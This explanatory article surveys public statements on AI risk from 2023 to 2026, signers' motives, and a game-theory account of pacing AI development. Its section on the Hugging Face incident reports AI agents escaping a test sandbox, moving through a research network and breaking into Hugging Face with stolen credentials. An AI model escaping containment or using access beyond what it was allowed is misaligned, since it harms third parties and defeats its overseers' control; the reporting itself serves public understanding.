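# Public statements on AI risk by researchers and executives: purposes and effects

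## What are public statements on AI risk?

Public statements on AI risk are short texts in which researchers, company executives and other prominent people warn of dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). They began to appear regularly in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, called for a six-month pause in training the strongest AI systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. More statements followed, and in July 2026 over a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them.

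Many of the signers build the technology they warn about. They run or work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable AI models. This makes some readers take the warnings more seriously and others suspicious of them. When the July 2026 statement came out, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) stressed how closely the signers were involved in the work, and quoted a reply from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop."

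### How a short statement differs from a paper, a policy or an essay

A short statement runs from one sentence to a few paragraphs. It has named signers, and it either warns of a risk or makes one request.

A technical paper contains methods and results, so other researchers can check it for mistakes. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the new code in its codebase. An outsider with the right access could check that figure, but nobody could do the same for a statement about what the world's priorities should be.

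A safety policy is a company's promise about its own conduct. OpenAI's policy has a top risk tier called "critical", and according to Nolan, the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. People who sign a short statement usually describe a danger or say what somebody else should do about it, without promising anything themselves.

Some executives write long essays, in which a single author has room for mechanisms, forecasts and second thoughts. Detailed proposals tend to appear separately from joint statements, which have little room for detail because hundreds of people must accept the text. The Next Web notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested an agency with the power to halt a dangerous release, but the statement he signed in July 2026 does not include that proposal.

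### The main statements

Some signers of public statements on AI risk only put a concern on record, while others ask governments to act. A few make demands of AI companies, sometimes their own employers, as current and former AI company staff did in the 2024 Right to Warn letter. A single statement can serve two of these purposes, as the earliest major statement did.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a seven-paragraph open letter, about as long as short statements get. The signers called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers also asked governments for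 many other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that, by contrast, makes no request. The signers put extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it hoped to open up discussion. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis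 of Google DeepMind and Amodei. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. Its lead organisers came from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The call gives examples, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, but endorses no particular limit and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats.

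FLI followed a month later with a 30-word statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI has defined the threshold inconsistently. The introduction to its *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that beats all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most cognitive tasks". An AI system could reach the "most" threshold well before the "essentially all" threshold, and any government drafting a ban would have to choose between them.

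*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated 28 July, came from people inside AI companies. The signers argue that AI companies believe they may be close to automating their own research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they say, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves, without necessarily stopping it.

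The shared text commits signers only to having the option to slow down. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and some news reports got this wrong. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opened with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". Some signers go further in their individual comments, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

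That difference persuaded at least one earlier sceptic to sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball objected to the superintelligence statement because it didn't explain how a ban would work. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

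| Statement | Date | Organiser | Core wording | Who could sign | Signers (date of count) | What the signers asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "pause for at least 6 months the training of AI systems" | Anyone | 31,810 (3 August 2026) | AI labs: stop training systems stronger than GPT-4. Governments: step in if they refuse |
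| *Statement on AI Risk* | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." | AI scientists and other notable figures | More than 300 (30 May 2023) | Nothing specific |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 22 September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and others | "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" | People and organisations of high standing, after review | Over 300 people and 90 organisations (30 July 2026) | Governments: agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 |
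| *Statement on Superintelligence* | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Anyone | 71,390 (26 July 2026) or 134,015 (3 August 2026) | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 (2 August 2026) | US government: support an international effort to build tools for pacing |

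Signature totals are a poor basis for ranking the statements. Anyone with a web browser can sign FLI's texts. The pause letter had over 1,100 signatures at the end of March 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and more than 30,000 a year later (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). It has gained fewer than 2,000 since. The superintelligence statement has two official totals. Its own site showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI's main site showed 134,015 about a week later. One week of signing is unlikely to account for the difference, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

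CAIS, by contrast, confirmed each signer by email or personal contact. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* reported more than 300 signers at launch, far fewer than FLI had, but they included the heads of what TIME described as the three most advanced labs.

About 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (including DeepMind) signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a rough estimate by Andrew Trask. He divided the number of signers at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. His figures appear in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Though the share is small, some signers are senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several Anthropic founders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. In *Pacing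 the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The total had grown from 1,134 to 1,324 by the time the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August.

Meta's position had also changed, at least in part. No Meta leader signed in 2023, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in 2026. The Next Web reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom."

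People outside the industry have also kept writing statements. A group of online video creators has been collecting signatures for Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a two-sentence call for a global slowdown through international agreements. CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The company employees had carefully avoided asking for such a slowdown.

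### What the signers fear

The statements cover many harms, from lost jobs to the erosion of democracy. The arguments for slowing down or setting limits rely mainly on three fears.

The simplest risk is misuse, where somebody uses a working AI system to hurt people. The red lines call lists engineered pandemics, mass disinformation and the manipulation of individuals, including children. The organisers' examples of possible prohibitions include social scoring, autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Misuse gets worse as models improve because the same skills can be used to help or to harm. A model that can find a flaw in a company's software for its security team can also find it for a thief. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher who is now a vice-president at Meta, made this point when she signed *Pacing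 the Frontier*. In her group's tests, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can already find and exploit flaws in real software, which could lead to large-scale cyberattacks if there are no safeguards.

People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Researchers call it misalignment when a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, and Nolan adds that the divergence may go unnoticed until the system has more autonomy or ability. Developers can observe how a model behaves in a test, but a Google DeepMind employee whom thezvi quotes under the name Xerxes says that nobody can yet test whether it will behave the same way later, with more power and more at stake. Meanwhile, companies keep giving these systems more freedom to act. Extinction is the most extreme outcome feared from loss of control, though it could also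 result from misuse, for instance with an engineered disease. The CAIS sentence doesn't specify how extinction would happen, so people with quite different scenarios in mind could sign it.

The newest of the three fears is about automated AI research, also known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* is the only one of the five statements about it. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster than people could, there is less time to find and fix faults just as they become more dangerous. Gao compares the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The signers as a group are more careful and say that the size of the speed-up is hard to predict. Their case depends only on a real chance that oversight falls behind, not on a particular forecast.

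This fear also makes the other two worse. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks that raise the stakes of both misuse and misalignment. He worries that protective work may not keep up. The AI researcher David Krueger sees the danger in the combination. He told Nolan that it was "insane" to let AI systems improve themselves and to hand them control when it was unclear whether they were aligned.

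### The Hugging Face incident

A week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily lost control of some of its own models. It had been measuring how well they could hack, with a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explained that, to see the models' full ability, it ran the test without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its released products, and relied on isolation instead. The models worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where they could not browse the internet but could install software packages through an internal server.

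The models got out through that server by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its software, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test. They then broke into its production systems using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gives a fuller account and dates the main events. An agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and by the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. Its staff linked it to Hugging Face a day later and told the public on 21 July. The August account also reports that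 many agents already had the answer to their task, which complicates the first story, in which the models simply went looking for answers. These agents carried on because they had wrongly reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had obtained the answer.

An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this. Deployment means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or within the company, and many safety checks come just before it. The trouble started earlier, during testing, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented it.

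It is hard to say how far the break-in explains the statement. News reports linked the two, and Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the labs. But Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause a month earlier, and the signers' shared text does not mention Hugging Face. It is about automated research, whereas the agents were taking a hacking test and were not helping to design a successor. The incident is better evidence for the fear of losing control. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot", and on the day the statement appeared Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden its defences.

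## Why do researchers and executives sign them?

Most signers never explain why they signed. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out, 1,134 people had signed it and 70 of them had left a public comment. Those 70 chose to comment and knew that strangers would read what they wrote, so their reasons may not be typical. Still, their reasons were much the same as those given by people who signed earlier statements: to make a worry easier to voice, to put their expertise behind it, to act on their conscience, or to get help with a problem that no company can solve alone.

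### What pause-letter signers said in 2023

The most systematic evidence comes from *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and others filled in an online form that asked for written answers and ratings from 1 to 5. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

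Struckman and Kupiec write that "almost none" of those who signed the letter calling for a six-month pause had considerable hope of one, though they give no exact count. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected six months of restraint. Several signers did not like the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read all seven paragraphs.

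A large majority of these signatories did not share the letter's worst fears or envision an apocalypse. They talked more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. They agreed that AI was moving too fast. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with every word of such a document, but that the letter's overall sentiment matched his own views.

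Even if a pause was not their goal, the signers wanted the attention of the companies, the regulators and the public, though they differed on which of these was likely to listen. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, put his hopes in regulators and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

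About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and the extra emails to MIT tilted the sample towards one university. Most interviews took place a month or more after the letter appeared, when it had drawn enormous publicity but had not led to a pause, so signers could easily say that publicity had been the aim all along. The finding that they disagreed with much of the text is more reliable, because it doesn't flatter them.

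### Making a worry easier to voice

One stated aim of the 2023 sentence on extinction was to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. A researcher is much less likely to look like a crank for signing a statement that Geoffrey Hinton has already signed than for being the first in the department to say that AI might kill everyone.

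Some pause-letter signers thought the same way. James Koppel, a software researcher whose main fear is extinction, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter was meant to unite as many people as possible around some common ground. He said he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously".

By 2026, at least some insiders were speaking very freely about AI risk. In comments that appear in thezvi's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. He saw a further 30% chance of a future that falls far short of what a wiser civilisation could achieve. He called these numbers very approximate and said they change from day to day. Nobody can show that the one-sentence 2023 statement made this openness possible, because AI models also became far more capable in between.

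Speaking up still carries risks for some people. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed openly but expected trouble from followers who want AI to go faster, and promised them to fight against a permanent pause. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces McCoy's comment in full. The anonymous signatures are also weak evidence against the idea that people sign for personal credit, since anonymous signers get none.

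### Lending authority

Outsiders can rarely judge how dangerous a new model is, so they look at who is worried. The Center for AI Safety relied on this when it announced its one-sentence statement as the work of "a historic coalition of AI experts". The Future of Life Institute had done something similar with its pause letter two months earlier, approaching hundreds of leading researchers in person weeks before publication. Baeza-Yates, who disliked the request, signed partly because the other names gave the letter a chance of public impact. Vardi, despite his objections, valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

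People who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* often began with their own experience. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had spent three years evaluating what models can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that the leading labs were very close to AI that beats even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

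These people have seen models and test results that the public has not, which is a good reason to listen to them about the speed of progress but a weaker one to listen to them about treaties and regulators. Some admit this. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools for pacing AI development should take and hopes they won't become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. According to The Decoder, he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

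A thousand signatures are better evidence that insiders are worried than that pacing would work. The same was true in 2023, when Vardi's signature added credibility to a text he largely rejected.

### Acting on conscience

Some signers give no strategic reason. The Google engineer Robert O'Callahan signed "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement." In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) also replied to people who accuse signers of hyping their products or wanting rules that suit their employers. He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected the accusations came partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if AI developers really believed things were this serious.

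Others see a duty that comes with the work. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom and wrote that the world should take the time to do it right. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race" with no assurance that the technology would serve the public interest. Geoff Penington of OpenAI expressed a more personal regret, writing that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

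In 2023 signatories often expressed this motive as professional pride. Winfield called the rush to release poorly understood models "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway that moved fast and broke things. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), made a similar comparison, saying that a civil engineer with a new bridge design would not just build the bridge and let the public try it.

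Outsiders can't easily verify that someone signed out of conscience, since everyone would like to have that motive. Acting on it also carried little risk for people at Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026, because both companies endorsed the text. Thomas's comment is more convincing than most because he went well beyond the statement he signed. He would have preferred it to be about avoiding disaster rather than realising AI's potential.

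But if there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, why do he and others like him go on building the technology? Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to do research at a frontier lab that makes models more capable. The signers usually answer that the race would go on without them.

### Asking for what no company can do alone

McCoy thought *Pacing the Frontier* was the first reasonable letter of its kind because its signers wanted the government to do something the labs could not do by themselves. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wrote that the labs could not do it alone because competition rewards whichever company or country moves fastest and accepts the most risk, and that automated AI research could make this much worse. He wanted democratic decisions about the pace of progress, which he thought would first require far more openness about how companies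 train their models and use them internally.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may also be an obstacle, as Penington mentioned. Companies that privately agreed to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel, so a government may have to permit the arrangement first.

Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted to prepare in case the world urgently needs a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". He thought it prudent to start early because the necessary trust and mechanisms would be hard to build at short notice. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed that any change of pace would need preparation, and he was glad to see a consensus across the labs.

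Pause-letter signers had described the same trap three years earlier. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies did not want to destroy the world but were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust each other to do the same. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped that the letter would give cautious companies "some cover". Perilli was unconvinced, saying that somebody with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver human-level AI would not let a group of researchers get in the way.

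### Common knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety also used the term "common knowledge" when it introduced the 2023 sentence on extinction, which Schulman had signed too. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

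The extra layers affect what people do. Suppose an engineer at Google and an engineer at OpenAI would each refuse to work on a certain military project if the other refused too.

1. Neither knows the other's view. Each expects to stand alone, so both do the work.
2. The Google engineer hears from a friend that the OpenAI engineer would refuse if others did. But the OpenAI engineer has heard nothing, still expects to stand alone and will probably do the work. The Google engineer can figure this out, and does the work too.
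3. The OpenAI engineer now hears about the Google engineer from a different friend. Each knows the other's view, but neither knows that the other has heard. Each still has reason to fear that the other expects to stand alone.
4. Both sign a public letter. Each can see the two names and knows that the other can see them as well, so that particular doubt disappears.

The US Department of War wanted to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing too (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). They accused officials of making each company afraid that its rival would yield, and wrote that this tactic "only works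 if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and the total later approached a thousand. This growth would fit with each new name making the next person feel safer signing, although press coverage could also explain it.

The letter did not keep the companies united. Within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, OpenAI made its own deal, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to Fortune (2026). The employees had learned where other employees stood, but executives negotiate the contracts, and common knowledge can help with coordination only if it concerns the people who make the decision. *Pacing the Frontier* did better in this respect because Dario Amodei signed it and two companies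 endorsed it. Google's and Meta's positions were less clear. When CNN asked them about the statement, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

### An example with two companies

This example shows when a public statement can change what a company does. Two companies each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists Company A's result first.

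| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that Company A assigns to Company B pacing. If A paces, it can expect 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 4*p*. If A races, it can expect 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so when *p* is above 2/3.

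Suppose that A starts with *p* at 50%. The expected payoff is 2 for pacing and 2.5 for racing, so A races. Then B's chief scientist and hundreds of its staff sign a statement in favour of pacing, and A raises its estimate to 80%. The expected payoff is now 3.2 for pacing and 2.8 for racing, so A paces. A's choice changed only because its belief about B changed, since the payoff for each outcome is the same.

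Company B makes the same calculation about Company A. B will pace its development only if it thinks A probably will too, so A has to consider what B believes about A as well as what B wants to do. This is why a public statement can achieve more than a private assurance. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part.

Suppose the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to automate its research would win the whole market. Racing is then worth 5 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for any probability *p*. Even if A were certain that B would pace, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which signatures cannot solve, however many there are. Both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would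 get if both paced.

An enforced penalty of more than 2 for racing makes pacing the better choice whatever the other company does. A smaller penalty can also help if the companies trust each other somewhat. With a penalty of 1.5, the lone racer's payoff falls to 3.5 and the payoff when both race falls to 0.5. The example is then a stag hunt again, and A should pace if it thinks the probability that B will pace is above 1/2. But any penalty depends on somebody being able to detect a company that races in secret.

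### Which situation the signers describe

*Pacing the Frontier* mostly describes a prisoner's dilemma. Its complaint about competitive pressure would also fit a stag hunt, since a company that paces alone does badly in both. But it says that the world lacks the tools to pace progress, and it asks a government to help build them. In a stag hunt, only trust would be missing, and the companies could simply exchange public promises. Wolfe's description of a market that rewards the biggest risk-takers also suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term in the title of its article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

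Schulman's view is closer to the stag hunt. He wants common knowledge, and he would also like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. That makes sense only if companies would keep to a voluntary arrangement or could build enough checks into it themselves.

Irving rejects the prisoner's dilemma altogether. He argues that the danger is now so great that stopping alone is rational, and that one lab stopping would make it easier for others to follow. In the example, this amounts to each company getting less than 0, the lone pacer's payoff, instead of 2 when both race. With the lone racer's payoff at 3, each company would then do better by pacing, whatever the other did. thezvi did not think things had reached that point, but had become much less sure after the Hugging Face break-in.

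The disagreement is therefore partly factual. It depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone and how likely a race is to end in disaster, and nobody has reliable estimates of either.

China makes the problem harder because US law can't bind it. The Treasury responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In the stag hunt, the Treasury is claiming that *p* is close to zero, and evidence could change that estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a sincere Chinese promise to pause would not be enough without a way to enforce it.

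O'Callahan thinks an agreement that lets each side check on the other would be very difficult but worth attempting. He argues that controlling AI is in the Chinese government's own interest, so there is no need to assume its talk of safety is insincere. He also points out that China's leading AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and that everyone would notice if they stopped. This is a limited safeguard, since a company could keep its best model secret while publishing others. But the leading US companies keep their strongest models closed, so China has even less evidence to judge them by.

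## Why are the statements so short?

Signatories disagree about how AI might cause harm, and even more about what to do about it, so each extra claim gives some of them a reason not to sign. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 statement to 22 words so that experts with different views of the risks and remedies could all accept it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which he thought would dilute the message. He also worried that "people might object to small details" in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

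A statement that makes many proposals could lose most of its potential signers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people are willing to sign something about AI risk, and each proposal in the text puts off a tenth of those who remain. One proposal would leave 900 signers, ten would leave about 350, and 30 would leave about 42.

Signers often accept wording they disagree with. Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) accepted that some signers did not fully agree with it. But a chief executive's signature can look like a promise by the company, so executives have more reason than professors to object to a single clause.

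### The four texts compared

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | CAIS sentence (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words | About 160 words |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction | None, though the introduction lists several | Progress too fast to understand or control |
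| Cause | A race between AI labs | None | None | Automated AI research |
| Who should act | AI labs, then governments | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Request | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, and adopt many new rules | Make the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence | Support work on tools for pacing |
| Timing | Immediately, for at least six months | None | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | None |

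The pause letter contained several clauses that the head of an AI company would find hard to accept. Its signers said that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". They also quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and replied, "That point is now" (Future of Life Institute). Sam Altman's stated objection was that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer points out that the CAIS sentence Altman signed two months later hardly had more nuance but did not mention a pause.

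Someone could accept the CAIS sentence without holding any view on how likely extinction was, how it might happen or who should prevent it. That helped it attract people from well outside the field, including the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the singer Grimes (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then spread to the big labs, where some employees signed it.

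The superintelligence statement is only eight words longer, but it includes a prohibition. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed again, and the signatories were much more politically diverse than before. The first signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. No head of a major AI company joined them.

The statement's two conditions did not win over its critics either, and a clause meant to soften a demand can give critics something new to attack. Dean Ball, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said he would have stayed silent if the text had just opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the superintelligence statement,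 because he had assumed that the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to please people like Ball. thezvi, whose *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* covers the exchange, doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

More broadly, Ball complained that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they share a goal and then make plans. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice.

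The length of a clause seems to matter less than what it commits signers to. *Pacing the Frontier* is seven times as long as the CAIS sentence, yet more than a thousand company employees signed it. Its drafters could name a cause and a government, and explain why companies don't slow down alone, because the request was mild. Signers had to support building the means to slow down but did not have to support using them.

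### Which company heads signed

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes | No | Not among the leading names |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No | Not among the leading names |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | No | No | Not among the leading names |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and later xAI | Yes | No | No | Not among the leading names |

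The last column is less certain than the others. The *Pacing the Frontier* website lists its best-known signers first, and Amodei is the only one of the five among them, but people kept signing after the launch.

Few people from the leading labs signed the pause letter. According to Fortune, the company heads who signed, apart from Musk, ran smaller AI businesses. They included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Mostaque also signed the CAIS sentence, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, did not sign it.

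The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, the blog Stephen's Lighthouse reported, although Leo Gao of OpenAI did. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, argued that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei would be easier to persuade than Altman or Zuckerberg. The title's appeal to their professed values is fair, since three of the five had already signed a warning about extinction. They probably declined to sign more because of the ban the statement called for than because they lacked concern.

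By July 2026 Altman had supported *Pacing the Frontier* without being one of its main signers. OpenAI endorsed the statement after its release, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. The heads of two younger companies, Tantum Collins of Inherent and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, signed it themselves. Notebookcheck named two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the organisers.

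Executives who wanted to say something more specific wrote their own texts, for which they didn't need a rival's agreement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists two from the same week. The day before the joint statement came out, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. The next day, Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

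### Signatures by company

On the evening *Pacing the Frontier* was released, Andrew Trask estimated what share of staff had signed it, and thezvi reproduces the figures behind his estimate.

| Company | Signers | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

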